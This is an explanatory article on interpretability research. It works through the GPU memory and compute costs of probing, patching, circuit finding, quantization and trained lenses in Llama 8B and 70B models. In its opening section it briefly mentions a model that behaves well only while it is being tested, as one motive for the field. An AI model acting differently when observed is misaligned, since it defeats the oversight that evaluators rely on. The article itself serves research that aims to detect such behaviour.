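# Memory Limits in Language Model Interpretability and Whether Findings Hold Above 7 Billion Parameters

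## What internal-state analysis reads and what it means for a finding to hold in a larger model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the examination of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Much of the interest in this field comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that behavioural tests alone will miss some failures, such as a model that behaves well only while being tested.

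Internal-state analysis studies activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. To obtain them, a researcher has to load the whole model into memory, run it, and save the relevant numbers before the computer discards them. This takes more memory as models grow, and much published work stops at models of about 7 billion parameters ("7B"), well below the size of the strongest systems. Its findings may therefore not apply to larger models.

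### One prompt inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a single prompt can illustrate the relevant parts. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built a viewer for a model's internal state and used it to follow the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters and 34 layers.

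The model first splits the prompt into about ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 2,560 numbers. The length of that list is the model width, usually written d. Each token's vector passes through the 34 layers in turn, and every layer adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

A layer makes its additions in two steps. In the attention step, information moves between tokens. Several attention heads work side by side, and each computes its own attention pattern, a table of weights that fixes how much each token's update draws on each of the tokens before it. A text of T tokens gives a table of T × T entries for every head in every layer, so the tables grow with the square of the text's length. In the MLP step (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network transforms each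 token's vector separately, without reference to the other tokens. If h is the vector that enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Because each step only adds, the residual stream at any height is equal to the initial vector plus the sum of everything that the heads and MLPs below have written into it. Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field, since it lets researchers split a result into contributions from individual components. They also describe a rough division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

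After the last layer, a matrix turns a vector into a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Only the last token's vector matters for predicting the next word. Attention gives each position access to itself and earlier positions but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains for a 32-layer model with a width of 4,096. For the Dallas prompt, Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of 92%.

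The prompt never mentions Texas, but when Zahedi and colleagues decoded the intermediate vectors into words, "Texas" ranked high at the Dallas token from layer 6 on. At the last token, "Texas" was the top word at layer 25, and "Austin" replaced it in later layers. This looks like a two-step computation, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But a decoded word is only suggestive evidence that the model uses that information, and many of the field's methods exist to test whether it does.

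### The methods, from coarse to fine

Keeping one vector per token per layer means storing roughly 350 vectors for the Dallas prompt. A researcher can keep far less data or far more, and this choice of granularity largely determines how much memory is needed. The order below is approximate because most of the methods can work at more than one level.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one labelled property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. It can work with just one vector per text, taken from a single layer. If the probe labels new texts correctly, the property is recoverable from that layer, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses this limitation in its review of the method.

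A lens decodes the vector at a given token and layer into a distribution over next words, and it needs no labels. A full picture requires decoding every token at every layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the intermediate vector, as though the model had stopped there. Vectors in the lower layers are often not yet in a form that the output step can handle, and two refinements correct for this. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a map trained for that layer. The Jacobian lens uses the average effect, across many texts, of small changes at that layer on the model's final layer.

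Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a chosen activation with its value from a different input, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Zahedi and colleagues give a clean case. Their prompt listed several countries with their capitals and ended with Russia. They overwrote the vector at the Russia token with the vector from the same prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21 the answer changed to Tokyo. From layer 22 on it stayed Moscow, because later tokens had by then already picked up what they needed. A related edit settles the question about Texas. Replacing only the "Texas" part of the Dallas vector with "California", at layer 21, turned Austin into Sacramento with 89% probability.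 Over a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city token could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases. At the last token the state was readable too, but there the model did not use it. A lens alone could not have told these two places apart.

Patching can target a whole vector or the output of a single head. Circuit finding examines the connections between components to find a circuit, a subset of connections that suffices for the model's behaviour on some task. ACDC, a well-known procedure, starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold. Each test needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates these effects instead, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of M (how fast M changes as the activation changes). It scores every connection using two forward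 runs and one backward run. This is faster but uses more memory, because many activations from the forward run must be stored for the backward run. Circuits are seldom complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

Dictionary learning changes the unit of analysis. Individual entries of an activation vector tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that re-expresses the vector h as a much longer list z, in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds h from that list. Its standard training objective is to minimise

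‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of z)

where λ sets how strongly training favours short lists. Each entry of z is a feature, and many features match a concept that a person can name. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) uses the same idea to imitate the model's MLPs, and a feature in one layer can write to that layer and to all later ones. With it, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on one prompt. This is the finest description in common use. It is also the most demanding, since somebody has to train the dictionary on activations from a large body of text and then hold it in memory next to the model.

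### Why so much work stops near 7 billion

Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have a fixed amount of memory. Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so Hugging Face's guide *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory* gives a rule of thumb of 2 GB per billion parameters. A 7B model therefore takes about 14 GB before temporary buffers and other overhead, a figure Sebastian Raschka also gives. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a widely available GPU, has about 24 GB, which leaves about 10 GB for activations and whatever else the experiment needs.

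At 70 billion parameters, the weights alone take 140 GB of memory. The A100 and H100, the standard data-centre cards of recent years, have 80 GB each, so the researcher has to split the model across at least two of them (sharding). Two cards leave 20 GB for everything else. Ordinary use of the model on a short text needs little memory beyond the weights, but recording its internal state can need a great deal more.

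The boundary at 7 billion parameters comes from the memory sizes that manufacturers sell, not from the equations above, and it rises for laboratories that can get larger cards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the H200 at 141 GB, which would hold a 70B model with practically no room to spare, and the B200 at 192 GB, which would leave about 50 GB free. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) judged models of up to 70 billion parameters feasible for groups with 80 GB cards and described anything larger as a leap in technical complexity. Their example is a model of 530 billion parameters, which occupies about 1 TB across several machines.

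Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, also lets larger models fit in the same memory. Hugging Face measured a model of about 15 billion parameters at 29 GB in 16 bits, 15 GB in 8 bits and 9.5 GB in 4 bits. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports using three RTX 4090s to run a 70B model, even at 4 bits. Quantization suits text generation because small errors in the scores rarely change which word scores highest, but researchers who record activations care about the values themselves. Hugging Face warns that 4-bit models can often give different results even in ordinary use. Strictly speaking, a finding from a quantized model has been shown only for that version of the model.

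### Four claims inside "it holds at scale"

A group that repeats a 7B experiment on a 70B model and reports that the finding holds could mean any of four things.

Saying that a finding holds in a larger model could mean that the experiment still fits in memory, finishes in reasonable time and gives usable output. This is a claim about engineering, and the larger model could still work quite differently inside.

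A finding could be said to hold in a larger model if that model uses the same algorithm, meaning the same sequence of steps from input to answer. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, the hypothesis that their internal representations converge as well. They find more support for the weak version. Their example is induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, two kinds of attention head are enough to do this. One copies information about each token to the position after it, and the other uses that information to find what followed B the last time. In larger models the mechanism is more complex and these two kinds of head no longer fully describe it, but the model still matches an earlier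 repetition and retrieves what came next.

A stronger claim is that the same kinds of component perform the computation in both models at similar relative depths, where layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 40 of 80. Heads can't be matched by number, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five respects in which components of two models can correspond. In its test on small models, heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at consistent points in training, but their locations in the model were much less consistent.

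Finally, the claim could be that measured quantities, such as the size of a circuit, the accuracy of a probe or the strength of an effect, stay similar or change predictably as models get larger. If a circuit takes up 5% of the heads at each of four model sizes, it is reasonable to guess that it will take up about 5% at a fifth. Two sizes are too few to establish such a trend.

In an invented example, some claims about a small model hold in a larger one and others fail. A 16-layer model with 1 billion parameters reads "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" and predicts "Thursday". Patching shows that six heads find the most recent day and that an MLP in layer 10 moves it forward by one. Removing one of the heads lowers accuracy from 95% to 20%. Patching also works on an 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters. When researchers overwrite the activations for "Wednesday" with those for "Saturday", the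 larger model answers "Sunday", and further patches confirm that it uses the same two steps. The claims about the method and the algorithm therefore hold. The claims about components and quantities fail, because the advance now happens in MLPs around layer 20, a quarter of the way up instead of five-eighths, and the circuit has 90 heads, any one of which can be removed without lowering accuracy by more than a point. An engineer who relied on the small model and tried to disable the mechanism at layer 50, the corresponding depth, would miss it.

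Measurements can also match when the mechanisms differ. A probe for the next day of the week could reach 97% accuracy in both models even if the larger one had memorised the days as a fixed phrase instead of advancing the current day by one.

How much this matters depends on the use. Someone using a probe as a warning signal needs it to run and stay accurate, and the algorithm matters less, but someone who wants to edit a component has to know where it is. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that the leading models differ so much in training data and design that each needs its own analysis. That may be too strong, given the evidence for shared algorithms, but data and design affect every comparison of sizes. If a 7B and a 70B model come from different developers, a difference between them may not be due to size. Families of models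 trained on the same data, such as the Pythia models that Trott used, allow a cleaner test.

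## How much memory it takes to record an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model

The memory an experiment needs depends on both the model's size and what the researcher records. Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open models, includes 8B and 70B versions of the same design, so they are easy to compare. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the 8B model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 attention heads per layer and an MLP width of 14,336. The 70B model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192, 64 heads per layer and an MLP width of 28,672.

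The figures below are for one prompt of 1,024 tokens (about 4,000 characters of English), with each number stored in 2 bytes. In the formulas, L is the number of layers, d the model width, H the number of heads per layer, m the MLP width and T the number of tokens. A gigabyte here is a billion bytes.

| Item | Bytes | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 × parameters | 16 GB | 141 GB |
| Residual stream at every layer | 2 · L · T · d | 0.27 GB | 1.3 GB |
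| MLP activations | 2 · L · T · m | 0.94 GB | 4.7 GB |
| Attention patterns, 1,024 tokens | 2 · L · H · T² | 2.1 GB | 10.7 GB |
| Attention patterns, 8,192 tokens | 2 · L · H · T² | 137 GB | 687 GB |
| Separate full-width output of every head and MLP | 2 · L · (H + 1) · T · d | 8.9 GB | 87 GB |

The formulas follow from the array shapes listed in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* from TransformerLens, a widely used open-source interpretability library. For example, the residual stream of the 8B model takes 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 4,096 = 268 million bytes.

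A 24 GB card can hold the 8B model's weights along with the residual stream, MLP activations and attention patterns for this prompt, which take about 19 GB in total. The separate head and MLP outputs don't fit, because they and the weights alone take 25 GB. Recording these outputs for the 70B model brings the total to 228 GB, which fits on three 80 GB cards with 12 GB to spare.

These are minimum figures. By default, TransformerLens uses 4 bytes per number, which doubles every row. It can also store the raw attention scores alongside the final attention patterns, which doubles the attention-pattern row again. Llama's MLPs compute two vectors of width m and multiply them, and the table counts only the product.

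### Why separate head outputs grow fastest with model size

Each attention head in either model produces 128 numbers per token (4,096 / 32 in the 8B model, 8,192 / 64 in the 70B model), which an output matrix converts into a full-width vector that is added to the residual stream. In ordinary use, the model computes only the sum of these vectors over all heads in a layer, which is one full-width vector per token. Edge-level circuit finding measures how much one head influences one later component, so it requires each head's vector separately. Including one MLP output per layer, that makes 1,056 full-width vectors per token in the 8B model and 5,200 in the 70B model.

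From 8B to 70B, the number of layers grows by a factor of 2.5, and the width, the MLP width and the number of heads all double. The other activation rows depend on the layers and one of the doubled quantities, so they grow 5-fold. The separate outputs depend on the layers, the heads and the width, so they grow almost 10-fold. Each head has size 128 in both models, so the number of heads is d/128, and the formula for the separate outputs is close to 2 · L · T · d²/128. The number of parameters also grows roughly with L · d², so the memory for the separate outputs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model. For prompts longer than about 1,900 tokens (8B) or 1,700 tokens (70B), recording them takes more memory than the weights.

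The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer lens.HookedTransformerConfig* warns that storing these outputs can be "very memory intensive for large models", and the option is off by default. Storing the 128 numbers per head and applying the output matrix later, to one head or one layer at a time, uses less memory and loses no information. Since 32 × 128 = 4,096, this takes the same amount of memory as the residual stream, 0.27 GB for 8B and 1.3 GB for 70B.

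Some methods, however, need all the outputs at once. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a mask with one entry for every edge, or connection between two components. Each component then reads its own mixture of all earlier outputs, so the program has to keep a list of those outputs instead of the usual running sum. Where the mask removes an edge, the component reads the corresponding output from an altered prompt, which requires a second list. At 70B and 1,024 tokens, the two lists would take 174 GB. Bhaskar and colleagues applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, by spreading the training over several GPUs.

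### Why fast attention code never stores the patterns

Attention patterns grow fastest as the text gets longer. Increasing the length from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, a factor of 8, makes them 64 times larger. They take more memory than the separate head outputs once the number of tokens exceeds the model's width, which is about 4,100 for 8B and 8,200 for 70B.

Ordinary use of a model doesn't take this much memory, because a head uses its pattern only as weights for an average. For each token, the head scores the earlier tokens, takes the exponentials of the scores, divides them by their sum to get weights, and averages the earlier tokens' value vectors with those weights. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention process the earlier tokens in blocks. They keep a running sum of the exponentials and a running sum of the exponentials times the value vectors, and divide the second by the first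 at the end. To prevent overflow, they also track the highest score so far and rescale both sums when a higher one appears. Each block of scores stays in the GPU's small on-chip memory only until the next block overwrites it, so the full table is never stored. The result is the same average apart from rounding.

A researcher who wants the attention patterns has to switch to a slower implementation that writes them out. It needs to hold only one layer's patterns at a time, which at 8,192 tokens take 4.3 GB for the 8B model and 8.6 GB for the 70B model. Memory use reaches the totals in the table above only if the researcher keeps the patterns from every layer. To see only where the last token attends, the researcher needs just one row of each pattern, which takes 84 MB across all heads and layers of the 70B model.

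### Time against memory in patching

Activation patching stores only the replacement value for one component and a single number for the change in the output, but it requires a separate run for each component. Testing each head and each MLP as a whole takes 1,056 runs per prompt for the 8B model and 5,200 for the 70B model. If each run of the 70B model takes half a second, that is about 43 minutes per prompt, which is practical for a few prompts.

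Testing at the finer level of individual neurons would take an impossible number of runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They count each entry of an MLP's activation vector at each token position as a separate neuron. Counted the same way, Llama 70B has 2.3 billion, and testing one per run would take 37 years at half a second per run.

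The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. The same rule gives 1.6 million edges for Llama 8B and 40 million for 70B. ACDC, which tests edges one by one, would need about 230 days for a single prompt on the 70B model at half a second per run.

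Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the same three runs, however many components there are, but it requires both prompts' activations and the gradient at every site. Simply storing all three for the residual stream, the attention heads (128 numbers each) and the MLP neurons takes 4.4 GB for the 8B model and 22 GB for the 70B model. With the weights, the 70B total is 163 GB, slightly more than two 80 GB cards hold.

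Scoring edges takes much more memory. The program needs the difference in every component's full-width output, which takes 87 GB at 70B. It also needs a gradient at each input of each later head, and storing up to three gradients per head would take another 258 GB. It can avoid most of that 258 GB because the backward run goes through the layers one at a time. The program multiplies each layer's gradients by the stored differences as they arrive, adds the results to the edge scores and discards the gradients. The scores add only 40 million numbers.

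The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, and Kramár and colleagues identify two cases where this makes the method miss important components. In the first, an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. A small change in its scores barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even when a full patch would shift its attention to another token. In the second, a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so a small error in either can make the estimate far too small. Their improved version, AtP*, addresses the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly. For the second, it repeats the backward pass once per layer with that layer's gradient set to zero. Llama 70B would need 80 extra backward passes, with the saved activations kept in memory throughout.

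They recommend using the estimates to rank the components and then testing the highest-ranked ones with real patches. This identifies components that were ranked too high, but can miss those that were ranked too low. The errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, four components accounted for 80% of the error in one test.

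### What gradients and batches add

A gradient is the same size as its activation, so storing gradients doubles any activation row in the table. Computing the gradient at a single early layer still requires keeping values from the forward pass for all the layers above it. Gradients for the weights would add another 16 GB for the 8B model or 141 GB for the 70B model, but patching does not need them, so researchers freeze the weights first. Training lenses or dictionaries takes more memory, since lenses produce vocabulary-sized outputs and dictionaries have their own parameters and optimizer state.

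Running several prompts as a batch multiplies the memory needed for everything except the weights. With eight prompts of 1,024 tokens, the separate head and MLP outputs take 71 GB for the 8B model and 698 GB for the 70B model.

Many circuit studies use much shorter prompts. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) includes a task made up of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used 70 of these sentences, partly because that number fitted more easily into GPU memory and partly because larger sets did not give much better results. At 20 tokens each, storing the separate outputs for 70 sentences would take 12 GB in Llama 8B and 119 GB in Llama 70B. Tigges and colleagues did not look for circuits in the two largest models of the model family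 they studied, which have 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because it would have taken too much computation.

### General ways to save memory

Recording fewer sites or tokens saves the most memory. One residual-stream vector from one layer takes 8 KB in the 8B model and 16 KB in the 70B model. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used this approach on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They fixed the layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth. For multiple-choice questions they kept only the vector at the answer letter, and for open questions they averaged the vectors over a few relevant tokens. However, a researcher who chooses the wrong layer or token misses the information and has no recording of the others to check.

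Researchers can also compute a summary during the run and discard the activations. NNsight, the software by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, runs the researcher's code inside the model's computation and returns only the values marked for saving. This works well when the question is settled beforehand, but a new question requires running the model again.

Offloading moves data from the GPU to the computer's main memory, which is cheaper and often larger, but the transfer takes time. At 25 GB per second, moving 87 GB takes about 3.5 seconds. If the run that produced the data takes half a second, the transfer takes about seven times as long. A program can avoid some of the delay by transferring one layer's data while it computes the next.

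Recomputation, usually called gradient checkpointing in software libraries, stores only the residual stream at each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward run. For the 70B model, this takes 1.3 GB plus the working memory for one layer, and adds roughly one extra forward run. Recomputation helps less with methods that compare components in distant layers, because they need outputs from many layers at the same time.

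Sharding a model across GPUs doesn't change the model, and the recorded activations differ only by small rounding errors, but it requires more money and engineering time. TransformerLens can place different layers on different GPUs, but each added GPU means more transfers between them, and the researcher's code has to track which GPU holds each activation.

Quantizing the weights makes the model smaller. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) puts the 70B weights at 35 GB in 4 bits, which fits on one 80 GB card. But the usual schemes quantize only the weights and leave the recorded activations in 16 bits, so the separate head and MLP outputs would still take 87 GB, more than the card holds.

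Quantization can also distort a comparison between model sizes. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), the original LLaMA 7B and 13B models ran at native precision, while the 33B and 65B models ran in 8 bits because of memory limits. A difference between the smaller and larger models could then come from size, precision or both.

### Whether quantization changes the findings

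Several tests from 2025 and 2026 address this directly, and the answer depends on the number of bits and on what the researcher measures.

Quantization has little effect on coarse counts of neurons. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, 23.4% of the neurons never became active in the 16-bit version, and the figure was almost the same in the 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to the predictions changed more, for example from 1,487 to 1,113 in the 4-bit version of Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad saw no drastic change that would discourage quantization, but similar counts don't establish that individual neurons keep the same function.

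Individual features are more fragile. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied sparse autoencoders trained on full-precision models, unchanged, to quantized versions of those models run on the same text. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. In Gemma-2-2B, 99.1% of the active features survived at 8 bits, 81.3% at 7 bits, 51.3% at 6 bits and 12.4% at 4 bits. Pythia-70M, a far smaller model, showed a similar decline.

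The usual check on a quantized model would have missed some of this damage. At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than the original by Duan's main measure, even though almost a fifth of its features had fallen below the threshold. The 4-bit result, however, probably overstates the problem for typical users. Duan used a simple method, rounding each weight to the nearest available value, which at 4 bits also raised Gemma's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 46%. More careful 4-bit methods may preserve more features, but Duan did not test them. At 6 bits, no feature fell below a correlation of 0.5, so most of the loss there was partial.

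Circuit finding can fail even at 8 bits if the activations lose precision as well as the weights. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted all the weights and activations of GPT-2 to an 8-bit format and ran ACDC, which identified the edges of a known circuit much less accurately. Patching one edge often changes the activations only slightly, and the 8-bit format rounds small changes away, so an edge with a small effect appears to have none. For example, the next number above 16 in this format is 18, so adding 0.9 to 16 gives 16.

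Their solution keeps the head being tested in 32 bits, the other heads in 8 bits and the rest of the model in 16 bits. The high-precision weights stay in main memory until the GPU needs them. This cut memory use by up to 30% and running time by up to 80% compared with ordinary ACDC, and it recovered the circuit far better than plain 8-bit quantization. The result is consistent with Duan's 99.1%, because Duan rounded only the weights and looked at whole activation patterns, whereas ACDC depends on small differences between two runs.

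Larger models may also be more sensitive to this kind of damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the attention heads that retrieve "Mary" in sentences like the one above, in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They switched off enough of these heads to remove 0.5 points from the lead of the right name over the wrong one. The other components made up for the whole loss in the smallest model, but 0.38 points of it remained in the largest. When they quantized these heads to 4 bits instead, the compensation again shrank with model size. The experiment simulated quantization only in selected heads, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary 4-bit model would lose. Still, the results mean that a successful check on a small quantized model is weak evidence about a larger one.

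None of the four tests includes a model above 12 billion parameters, so they don't show how well quantization works for a 70B model on one or two cards, where researchers need it most. For now, 8-bit weights look fairly safe for work with features. Findings from a 4-bit model, and any findings that rest on small patching effects, need at least a partial repeat at 16 bits.

### Storing activations on disk

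Some analyses need activations from far more text than one prompt, so the recording has to be stored on disk. Recording the residual stream across all layers takes 262 KB per token for the 8B model and 1.3 MB for the 70B model. A billion tokens would therefore take 262 TB for 8B and 1,300 TB for 70B, while the text itself would take about 4 GB. Reading the files back at 5 GB per second would take 15 hours for 8B and three days for 70B.

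Recording one layer is more manageable, at 8.2 TB for the 8-billion-parameter model and 16.4 TB for the 70-billion-parameter model. A program can also feed the activations straight into the analysis without storing them. Duan did this when comparing features over 500,000 tokens. Saving all 16,384 feature values for every token would have taken 16 GB for each version of the model, at 2 bytes per value. A correlation requires only a few running sums per feature, so the program updated those and discarded the values.

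In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) recorded models of 7 to 32 billion parameters solving 1,500 problems, usually five times each. They kept only five layers and every tenth token, but the archive still took up about 3 TB.

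## Decoding the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter model with trained lenses

Researchers have to train some of the tools that interpret activations, so interpretation often takes resources beyond those used to record the activations. Lenses are a fairly simple example. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniLens, a method efficient enough to train 482 lenses on Llama 3.3 70B, a later model with the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 70B.

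The OmniLens paper states that earlier trained lenses had reached models of at most 20 billion parameters, but that figure is too low. AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens*, a public repository, lists lenses for LLaMA models of 30 and 65 billion parameters, and Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, trained lenses on models of up to 32 billion. OmniLens is new in its coverage, with six lenses in every layer instead of one.

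### The logit lens and the tuned lens

For a vector h at some layer, the logit lens computes

LogitLens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W has one row for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens, which decodes hidden states with the model's own output layer, often fails. One reason is that what later layers add may be far from zero on average, and the lens skews every prediction by leaving it out. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction at most layers was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own. By the same measure, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and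 Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens corrects the vector before decoding it:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b)

The matrix A has d × d entries and b has d. Together they are called a translator, and each layer has its own. Training adjusts them to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution P and the lens's distribution Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

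where the sum runs over every vocabulary entry v. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 65 million tokens. Training a full set took less than an hour on eight GPUs. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) follows the same recipe for models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. To check whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues erased directions one at a time from the activations at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The directions that most affected the lens also tended to most affect the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

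### Two separate memory costs

A full translator for a model of width d has d² + d parameters, or 67.1 million when d is 8,192. One translator per layer adds up to 5.4 billion parameters for an 80-layer model. OmniLens reads six points in each layer, spread over the residual stream, the attention step and the MLP step, plus one point before the first layer and one after the last, for a total of 6 × 80 + 2 = 482. Full translators for all of these points would have 482 × (8,192² + 8,192) = 32.35 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model itself.

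Training the lenses takes more memory than storing them. Pettyjohn and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for its value, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the optimizer state. Training the full set would need 388 GB, in addition to the memory for the model.

The other demand on memory comes from the vocabulary, which has 128,256 entries in Llama 3. For every token, the training program has to hold the distributions of both the model and the lens, along with gradients. Pettyjohn and colleagues estimate from measurements on GPT-2 that this takes 7 bytes per vocabulary entry, or 0.9 MB per token. The program handles the reading points one after another, so this memory use doesn't grow with the number of lenses. It grows with the number of tokens processed at once, so splitting a batch into smaller pieces reduces it, but doesn't reduce the 388 GB.

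### Translators with fewer parameters

OmniLens replaces the full matrix with

A = I + B · C

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. C compresses the 8,192 numbers of h to r numbers, and B expands those into a correction of full width. B starts at zero, so training starts from the logit lens. With b included, the translator has 2dr + d parameters.

| | Full translator | Rank r = 64 |
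|---|---|---|
| Parameters per reading point | 67.1 million | 1.06 million |
| Parameters for 482 points | 32.35 billion | 0.51 billion |
| Memory for values, gradients and optimizer state | 388 GB | 6.1 GB |

Pettyjohn and colleagues tested how much accuracy low-rank translators lose on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768. They tried nine ranks from 1 to 384. At rank 64, the divergence from the model's output averaged 0.600 over all layers, compared with 0.543 for a full translator. At the last layer, the figures were 0.043 and 0.041. Higher ranks helped only a little. The rank-64 lens and the full lens agreed on the top word at 89% of positions in the last layer but only 57% in the first.

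It's unclear whether a rank of 64 is also enough for a 70B model. That is a twelfth of GPT-2's width but only 1/128 of Llama 70B's. In GPT-2, a rank of 8, about 1/96 of the width, gave a noticeably worse average divergence of 0.799. Trimigno and colleagues increase the rank with the width and recommend a rank of 1/32 of the width, which would be 256 for the 70B model. In their tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters, the divergences of low-rank and full lenses differed by 0.12 to 0.15 per layer on average. For 70B and 405B models, they analysed only memory use.

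The two groups also disagree about why low rank works. Trimigno and colleagues argue that full translators are already low-rank, mainly because one measure of their effective rank stays below 3% of the width. Pettyjohn and colleagues cut a trained full translator for GPT-2 down to rank 64 and found that last-layer divergence rose by 54%, whereas training at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens. This suggests that low-rank training finds a different translator that predicts about as well. The result is from one small model, but it means that compressing an existing lens is a poor substitute for training a smaller one.

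### Scoring only part of the vocabulary

OmniLens can reduce the resources needed to score the vocabulary by scoring only the k words to which the model gives the highest probability, and rescaling the model's and the lens's distributions to sum to 1 over those words. This biases the training objective. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and the model gives "Austin" 60%, "Dallas" 30% and "banana" 10%, while the lens gives them 20%, 10% and 70%. If training scores only the top two words, the loss is zero because "Austin" is twice as likely as "Dallas" in both distributions, even though the lens gives "banana" the highest probability. The divergence over all three words is 0.79.

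The unbiased version keeps the k top words and adds a random sample of the others, drawn in proportion to the model's probabilities:

estimate = Σ over top words of P · log(P / Q) + (1 − P_top) · average over sampled words of log(P / Q)

P_top is the total probability that the model gives to the top words. On average over many samples, the estimate equals the full divergence and its gradient equals the full gradient. But Q must now be the lens's true probability, which depends on the scores of all 128,256 vocabulary entries. The program computes their sum in blocks and discards each block after use, much as FlashAttention does with attention scores. This saves less memory than truncation.

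The table below shows results for GPT-2 with rank-64 lenses on the residual stream only. The last three columns show the divergence from the model's output, so lower is better.

| Words scored | Peak memory | Last layer | Average of 12 layers | First four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,257 | 16.3 GB | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 |
| Top 256 | 4.7 GB | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 |
| Top 256 and 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 |

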